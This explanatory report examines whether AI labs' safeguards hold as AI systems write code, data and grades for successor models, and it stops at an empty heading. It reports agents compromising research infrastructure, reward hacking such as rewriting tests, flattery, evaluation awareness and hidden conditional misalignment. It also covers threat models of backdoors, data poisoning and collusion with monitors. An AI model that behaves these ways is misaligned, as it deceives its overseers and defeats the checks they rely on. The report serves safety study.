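# Would AI Labs' Safety Guardrails Still Hold if AI Systems Helped Train Their Successors?

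## How are AI models trained and checked today, and where do people come in?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what such systems can do. A small number of companies, called labs, build frontier models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, publish long documents about how they train and test their models. Labs use guardrails, or safeguards, to keep a model from causing serious harm in training, testing or use. These include training the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, tests before release, software that scans conversations for misuse, and written policies on when to hold a model back.

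People do part of the work in all of these measures. They write principles, check examples, read test results and decide whether to stop. Labs are giving AI systems more and more of the engineering and research behind new models, a practice called automated AI research. Some of that work goes into successor models, new models whose training an earlier model partly designed, ran or checked. Whether the guardrails still hold after this change depends on exactly what people were doing in them.

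### Making the model

Training begins with pretraining, in which engineers have a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers, predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the guess would have been slightly better. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the result as "grown more than designed". Nobody wrote the rules the model follows, so nobody can look them up and check them. Developers have to make the model safe by shaping it and then watching what it does.

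The earliest guardrail is the choice of data. A system card is the safety report that a lab publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that other models generated. People choose the sources and set the rules for the software filters that remove duplicates and sort the material. Through synthetic data, an older model can affect its successor from the start of training, even if the lab does not build the successor from it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. When a lab starts afresh in this way, an older model can influence the new one only through the data, the training code, the grades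 and the tests.

A pretrained model continues text and does little else. Fine-tuning, which is further training, shapes how it behaves. At this stage the lab has to define good behaviour. Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to hold in a document it calls a constitution; other developers call theirs a "spec". The goal is for the model's aims and conduct to match what its developers and users intend, and the degree to which they match is called alignment. Anthropic also hires crowd workers, who choose between alternative answers, rate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

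In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model towards behaviour that earned a high score. Labs use this method to teach both skills, such as writing code that runs, and conduct. Pachocki reports that the grader for conduct is usually another AI, which compares the model's actions with the spec or constitution. Scores or corrections that come from a model instead of a person are called AI feedback. People already play a less direct part, writing the principles, designing the tasks and reviewing a sample of the grades. Pachocki calls the approach very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers and how well the model applies what it learned to new ones. It is also vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designers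 did not intend. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests can rewrite the tests.

People and monitoring software watch training as it runs, largely by reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts or answers. OpenAI tries not to grade this reasoning, on the theory that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad aims there if it is under no pressure to make its thoughts look good. Pachocki now says the company is becoming less able to rely on this monitoring. Labs also confine models in training to sandboxes, computing environments that are supposed to be sealed off from everything else.

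People can also halt training, and both companies did so in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, had compromised the company's research infrastructure. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built new monitoring. Such pauses affect less of a company's work than they may seem to. When OpenAI put further restrictions on Astra in August, the computing hardware used for reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59.2 percent within a week, but increased work on other models offset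 about 85 percent of the drop.

### Testing it and letting it out

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and labs use the results to decide on safeguards or release. Anthropic tests snapshots of a model from several points in training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which gives a better idea of the model's raw abilities. Red-teamers, who can be people or programs, try to make the model misbehave. Outside groups run some of the tests, but Anthropic ran most of those for Mythos 5.1 itself. Evaluation awareness has become more of a problem as models have become more capable. A model may recognise that it is probably being tested, and its behaviour in the test may then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

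People have to judge what test results mean, and informed people can read the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, is blunter and calls such assessments "a function of vibes". He says the numbers go up with each model, and the company then decides whether they have gone up enough to matter. He adds that these decisions are mostly good.

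AI labs usually use their new models internally first, often before any public release. This is called internal deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early signs of the model's strength worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a model back for a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use. Staff got access on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the system card came out on April 7. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a similar check, an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

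Once staff are using a model, other checks take over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists software that reviews activity logs after the fact, sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and classifiers, which are programs that sort text or actions into permitted and forbidden and can block the forbidden ones. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) points out that the after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover every employee or all usage on sensitive computing clusters. In code review, the most traditional of these checks, an engineer reads a proposed change before it enters the shared codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a Claude model now reads the proposed changes as well.

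Most large labs have a safety framework to guide decisions about public release, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. These frameworks are built around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the lab must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the outcome. All three rely on evidence that other people have gathered and summarized.

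Developers can release a model in stages, with checks in between. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. It later released models in the same class to the public with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current arrangement, in which everyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for the less restricted Mythos. Developers also monitor models after release. For example, OpenAI runs software that looks for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools on a customer's behalf.

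| Safeguard | What people contribute | Unstated assumption about those people |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and filtering of pretraining data | Choose sources, set filter rules, look at samples | Judgement: they can recognise harmful or slanted material, including text that a model wrote |
| Principles and fine-tuning examples | Write the constitution or spec, compare answers | Judgement: they can tell good conduct from conduct that merely looks good |
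| Grading in reinforcement learning | Design tasks and scoring rules, spot-check AI graders | Time: they see enough grades to catch a pattern. Independence: the grader does not share the model's faults |
| Monitoring of training runs | Read flagged reasoning and actions, pause the run | Time: they can look and react before training has moved on |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Design tests, attack the model, interpret results | Judgement: they can read the results. Independence: the model has not shaped the test |
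| Review before internal use | Examine an early version, hold it back if needed | Time: the company will wait for them |
| Code review and monitoring inside the lab | Read proposed changes, follow up alerts | Time: they can keep up. Independence: they do not lean on the model that wrote the code |
| Release decision and staged access | Weigh the evidence; approve, restrict or refuse | Independence: their picture of the model does not come from the model |
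| Monitoring in public use | Set alert rules, investigate flagged cases | Time: alerts reach someone who can act on them |

### Judgement, time and independence

The entries in the right-hand column depend on people being able to judge the output in front of them, having time to look at it, and being independent of what they check. When people wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments, a lab could more or less take these conditions for granted, because a reviewer was about as skilled as the author, worked at about the same speed, and was a different person.

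All of this is now under strain. Pachocki writes that the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. In 2025, OpenAI gave the faster pace of model releases as a reason to rely on tests that scale and to run slower, deeper checks only occasionally. Anthropic has since found that human code review has become a bottleneck because its engineers now submit much more code.

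AI reviewers can partly make up for a shortage of human time. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public chat service. But Claude writes most of the code that the Claude reviewer checks, and a Claude model also does the judging when the company measures how often Claude succeeds at coding tasks. Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, may well miss the same things. A lab that uses AI to fill a shortage of reviewers can therefore make its reviews less independent, and a safeguard that looks fully staffed may have lost the independence that made it useful.

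### Degrees of automation

How far people have withdrawn depends on what "AI helps train its successor" means, and the phrase covers very different arrangements.

In the mildest case, AI is a tool. A researcher plans the work, asks a model for a piece of code or an explanation, checks the answer, and decides what to do with it. Anthropic dates this phase at the company to roughly 2023 to 2025, when staff copied snippets from a chatbot.

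At a higher level of automation, AI runs whole experiments under human direction. A person sets the goal, and the AI writes the code, runs the experiment, reads the output and tries again. OpenAI says it reached this point by September 2026 with what it calls an automated research intern, a system that handles well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, people chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rubric, and AI agents worked on the problem, designing every experiment themselves.

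A further step is AI that also chooses the direction of the research. OpenAI aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, with less human input or supervision. The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people.

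No lab has reported reaching this last degree. Anthropic writes of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet", and OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. OpenAI's usage data support this, since high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of what its agents produce. But the boundary is not sharp. An agent that picks the next experiment within a project is already making small choices about direction, and a researcher who approves a plan drafted by an agent has given up part of the choice while formally remaining in charge. The middle degree is the one that matters for the safeguards today, because people still make the decisions, but more and more of what they know when they decide has passed through an AI system.

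### How a safeguard can fail

A guardrail can stop holding because it disappears, because it can't keep up with the work, or because the system it checks has influenced it.

A safeguard can disappear without anyone wanting it gone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on a platform for contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. That lapse had nothing to do with automated research, but automation adds a motive to remove safeguards, because a person who must approve each step soon becomes the slowest part of the process and a lab under competitive pressure has a strong reason to remove that step.

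When the work outpaces a safeguard, reviewers and testers still do their jobs, but they see a shrinking share of what happens or see it too late. OpenAI warns in its own framework that a major acceleration of AI research could reach the point where "current oversight practices are insufficient to identify and mitigate new risks".

When a model helps train its successors, the specific risk is that it could influence them in harmful ways. In a risk report from April 2026, Anthropic examined several routes by which a misaligned model could do lasting damage from inside the company, including undermining safety research, planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models, and poisoning those models' training data. OpenAI's framework likewise lists the risks that a model could collude with the models that oversee it or insert vulnerabilities into the safeguards' code. The companies prepare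 for these scenarios, but neither document presents them as having happened.

An older model can also influence its successor without any plan to do so. Suppose the older model tends to overstate how well a task went. If it writes training examples for its successor, the examples may pass on that habit, and if it also helps write the tests, they may not cover it. Anthropic raises the worry that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". An audit can find a filter that is off, and a backlog is obvious to anyone waiting in it. An inherited fault is harder to catch because developers normally look for faults in a new model by running tests, and in this case the older model helped write them.

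## How much of the work of building new models do AI systems already do?

An older model can pass its faults to a successor only through the work it does on that successor, so it matters how much of this work AI systems now do. Most of the numbers come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure themselves and choose what to publish. METR added an outside assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, but only part of its evidence is public.

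Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up computing infrastructure and oversee training runs. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the ideas to try next. AI has taken over much more of the engineering than of the research. Figures on AI's share of the engineering are also easier to trust, because a company can count lines of code but has no simple way to measure how good its research decisions are.

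### Code and output at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counted the merged lines that it could trace to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share slightly, because the tracing is incomplete and automatic generators produced some of the lines not traced to Claude. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

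The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but output per engineer was flat until 2025, so the choice makes only a modest difference.) Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When code takes almost no effort to produce, engineers ask for code they would once have gone without. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic presents these fixes as work that otherwise wouldn't have been done, so they didn't shorten the development of the next model by four years.

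Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that when recent AI agents wrote code changes that passed a standard software benchmark's automatic tests, the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Anthropic's count avoids part of this problem because it includes only code the company accepted.

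Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much a researcher's total output increases when they produce eight times as much code. If the code is as good and as concise as before, the standard economic models all predict that coding agents alone have more than doubled total output. Others at METR disagree, and the result depends heavily on that assumption about the code.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare their output with Mythos Preview to their output without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the estimate plausible. On a stricter reading, a fourfold gain would mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos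 actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a gain of that kind very unlikely.

There are good reasons to discount such answers. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, because of the survey's sample size and framing and because people have difficulty judging their own speedup. In a separate METR (2026) survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

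Controlled experiments would be better evidence than any survey, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) had been comparing developers' work with and without AI, but more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the experiment will understate the gain. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

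Anthropic's cleanest measurement uses a coding test rather than people's opinions. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is sound, but people set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, which is a large part of the work in ordinary research.

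### Can a model choose the next step?

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, it found a moment where the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

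Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. The setup favours the model because the set includes only moments where the person's choice could have been better. To check the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the person's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

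How good this makes the model depends on how often researchers go wrong, which the study did not measure. Suppose the two sets are typical of the moments when researchers go wrong and the moments when they don't. If the model does better than the researcher in 64 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second, it would do better overall only if researchers went wrong more than two thirds of the time. Few researchers go wrong that often, so a lab that let the model make every choice would probably do worse than it does now, though the model could be very useful as a second opinion.

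The judge is also a weak point. It had the outcome of the person's choice, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so it was comparing a known result with a guess. It was also a Claude model, so it may favor the same kinds of next steps that Claude suggests. Still, the rise from 51 to 64 percent came within months on the same kind of test, and Anthropic's view of it as an early signal seems about right.

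### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. In May, the agents' total running time was still lower than the total of human working time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI added up the hours agents ran, including agents started by other agents, and divided by eight. This counts time spent on dead ends in the same way as time spent fixing bugs, so Kahn was wrong to describe the figure as more than three days of "research output".

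Spending on agents has also risen steeply. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's supply of compute had also grown a lot, so agents can't explain the whole increase.

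The success figures show more about what people still do. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort researchers' tasks by how long they would take a person and to check whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which may well be the open-ended ones where an agent needs the most help.

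OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building and running experiments, to analysing and communicating the results. Output grew for every type of work between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure, already the largest category in January, grew further, and technical help and monitoring of training runs also rose notably. High-level planning is still a tiny share of the output, but the measure counts tokens, the small chunks of text that a model produces. A decision takes far fewer tokens than a program, so agents could influence planning more than that share suggests.

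OpenAI cites these measurements as evidence that it now has its "research intern", a goal it set in autumn 2025. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself. The definition is also modest, since people still define the tasks and direct the work. The automated researcher planned for 2028 is a much harder target, because a researcher has to work out what the task should be.

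### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the models themselves are improving, which none of these figures shows. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed the company's records of benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

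Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. The estimate is highly uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

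The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its analytical assumptions, and was 1.4 when it added other developers' models. METR suggests that the earlier scores may have understated what Anthropic's models could do, which would exaggerate the later jump, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

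Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could see a single jump when the Mythos class arrived and an otherwise unchanged pace. The newer unreleased models, which people outside the company could not have known about, make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for a majority of the speedup, perhaps about 80 percent. METR calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought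 hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Changes in training methods could also explain part of it. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and they have improved two to three times as fast as other models. But they first came out in 2024, so they can't easily explain a change of pace at Anthropic that began a year or so later.

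Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the redactions made them harder to check.

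Some earlier evidence supports METR's higher estimate. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2", a figure close to a threshold in its safety policy. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and said the public version had understated the overall acceleration. Anthropic's private estimate, made months before METR's, therefore gives the doubling some independent support. The 80 percent figure has little support except METR's judgement.

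### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger boost to researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The argument treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose each had been supplying half of the growth. If total growth doubles while compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to make up the difference. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

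Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra borrows a standard formula from economics and gives the two inputs equal weight:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays fixed, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Researchers who work faster also use up the easier ideas sooner, so they need still more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra estimates that they need roughly ten times the labour, but stresses that the number is very uncertain.

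In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement between the polls and the calculation striking, but it is weak support, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and the calculation is sensitive to its starting point. If overall progress had sped up by only 1.3 times, the low end of what METR thought plausible, the same steps would give a labour boost of about 2.6 times before the adjustment for harder ideas. Even so, staff can work much faster while overall progress speeds up only modestly, because a researcher who implements an idea in an hour instead of two days may still have to wait a week for the hardware to test it.

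### Is the loop closing?

If AI makes AI research faster, and that research produces better AI, each improvement could speed up the next. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, thinks this confuses doing well on tests with doing research. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, especially in coding and mathematics. Benchmarks measure the same kind of task, so scores can climb quickly without a matching gain in the ability to decide what is worth investigating. METR partly accepts this, since it limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and regards the link to broader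 ability as uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026 that gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did not have the papers, and the human researchers graded their results. The agents could set up experiments, but they made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. They worked alone, whereas researchers at the labs steer their agents, so the experiment has little bearing on whether AI speeds up a human team. It is evidence against the idea that today's agents could replace the team.

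Salvaggio also notes that METR's findings appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Tom's Hardware made a similar point about Anthropic's June figures, which it called self-reported and unaudited. A company about to sell shares has a reason to appear to be pulling ahead. But Salvaggio is wrong to suggest that METR was working for hire, and Anthropic's August report erred towards understating the acceleration.

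Anthropic answered the objection about judgement in June. It granted that nobody knows whether current methods can teach a model to choose the right problems. But it argued that new ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI is now good at. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, people who hand over everything else can each direct far more work. Anthropic also suspects that models may eventually acquire "research taste", as they have other abilities they once lacked.

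This is a good answer to the claim that AI can't speed up research without judgement of its own. It is less convincing as an argument that AI systems will build their successors without people, because people would still choose the direction of the research, and a few people directing a vast number of agents would limit how fast the research could go.

The other possible limit is compute. OpenAI says it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures for code and agent use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The middle position in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) fits the evidence well. If extra labour has already roughly doubled the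 pace, compute can't have been as tight a constraint as some economists believed, though it could still become one later. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but doesn't think runaway acceleration would inevitably follow.

According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

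### What people still do

The human role has shrunk most in writing code. In the spring of 2026, one Anthropic employee reported not having written any themselves for about five months. People are also doing less of the work of setting up experiments, running them and finding out why they crashed. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the office hours several teams held for researchers with technical problems, and one team has stopped holding them.

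People still choose the direction of the research, decide which results to believe, allocate compute and make the final decisions about each model. They also review code and step in when agents get stuck partway through long tasks. Researchers still choose the next step within a project, but a model can now sometimes suggest a better one.

These are mostly the senior parts of the job, and people used to prepare for them by doing the junior parts. A researcher who spends a week debugging a training run learns things about it that a summary would leave out. Another Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no clear reason, and added, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

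## Does safety training still work when AI systems write the data and give the grades?

Safety training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a lab uses to make a model honest, careful and unwilling to help with serious harm. People once wrote the training examples and graded the model's answers, but AI systems now do much of both, so an older model's faults can pass to its successor.

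### From human ratings to AI graders

Early chat assistants learned from human ratings. Workers read two answers to the same question and picked the better one, and developers trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The usual reward model gives each answer a score r and estimates the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

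If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and if one leads by two points, the chance that a person prefers it is about 88 percent. The assistant was then trained on the reward model's scores, because the model could score far more answers than any workforce could read. So even in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judged only a small sample of answers, and the reward model scored the rest by predicting what people would prefer.

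*Constitutional AI*, published by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in December 2022, showed that an AI system could also supply much of the training data. The researchers gave a model a short list of written principles. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a principle and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. These choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness, though people still rated helpfulness. The method saved labour and made the standard easier to inspect, because anyone can read a page of principles and object to it, which is hardly possible with many thousands of separate ratings.

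AI feedback has since become the normal way to grade conduct, and AI systems also write much of the training material. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic produced one set of examples, in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The researchers split the company's constitution into sections and generated scenarios to match. Claude drafted the user's message, then reviewed and improved it. A model wrote an answer under extra instructions to follow the constitution. Claude then read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

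That last rewrite mattered most. Without it, the trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of fictional test dilemmas, about 19 times the rate with it. Most of the benefit therefore came from one AI model's interpretation of a document that people had written. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 for this work because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove, a difference they knew about only from tests.

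By August 2026, Anthropic had also let a model design the training. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on alignment tests, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. In the wider project, people chose the benchmarks, ruled out methods that damaged general ability, and forbade Claude to distil its own alignment directly into the other model. An AI monitor enforced these rules by reading each proposed method before it ran.

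### How a grade changes a model

Imagine that the task is to tell a patient whether two medicines are safe together. The model in training writes several answers, say four. The grader, another model, receives each answer with its grading instructions and the relevant principles, and returns a number. If it returns 9, 7, 4 and 4, the training program subtracts the average, 6, which leaves +3, +1, −2 and −2. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the first two answers a little more likely and the last two a little less likely. In a common version of the method, the change is proportional to

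Σ (score − average score) × ∇ log p(answer)

Here p(answer) is the probability the model currently assigns to an answer, and ∇ log p(answer) is the direction to move the internal numbers to raise that probability. The program repeats this for many tasks.

This procedure doesn't check the grader, so the model moves towards whatever scored well, even if the score was wrong. If the grader gives half a point too much to answers that sound confident, a person who spot-checks a few grades won't notice. But that error pushes the model in the same direction every time, whereas random grading errors mostly cancel out. The same pressure acts on the chain of thought if a grader scores it, which labs try to avoid but have sometimes done by accident. The method also compares only answers the model has written, so it can't reward a good kind of answer that the model never gives.

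People still write the principles, design the tasks, pick the grading model, write its instructions and decide when to stop a run. But they no longer grade most of the individual answers, and training adjusts the model based on those grades.

### Learning to please the grader

Graders reward answers that look good to them, so models learn to give answers that look better than they are. This happens with human graders too. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, traces the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made the model far too flattering.

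An AI grader is also less able to correct a model's faults when it shares them. When Kutasov and colleagues tried to select good examples for their dilemmas, the reward model that Anthropic used at the time worked even worse than a general-purpose model instructed to look for misconduct. They think the reward model, much like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in such situations. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, add that a grader's blind spots may grow stronger from round to round if developers revise it using outputs it has already selected.

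Reward hacking is the extreme case of pleasing the grader. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that it no longer consists of isolated bugs, because large models can reason about how they are evaluated. The problem would still be fairly contained if models that cheated on coding tests did nothing worse.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) is evidence that the problem can spread. It studied reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning that the company uses for its own models. As Gong and colleagues summarise it, the hacking led to broader misbehaviour when the models acted as agents. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, cite a second finding, that filtering out the episodes in which a model had cheated did not remove the misalignment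 downstream. This matters more for successors, because a lab that deletes every visible hack from its training data may still pass on the effects.

Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. In an earlier experiment, a model fine-tuned only on insecure code endorsed AI dominance and extremist politics. Askin and colleagues measured how far the effect spreads across three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four kinds of task (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained models to behave badly on one combination of topic and task, then tested them on all the others. The misbehaviour spread easily between topics but less easily between kinds of task. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write misleading medical summaries. Testing the same topic with a different kind of task is therefore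 a poor way for a lab to find out how far a fault has spread.

Some of the remedies may also hide the problem. Inoculation prompting, for example, explicitly asks the model to behave badly during training so that it is less likely to do so later when nobody asks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can leave emergent misalignment in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it. Such a model could do well on ordinary tests and then misbehave when a real task resembled its training.

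### Traits that pass through data that looks harmless

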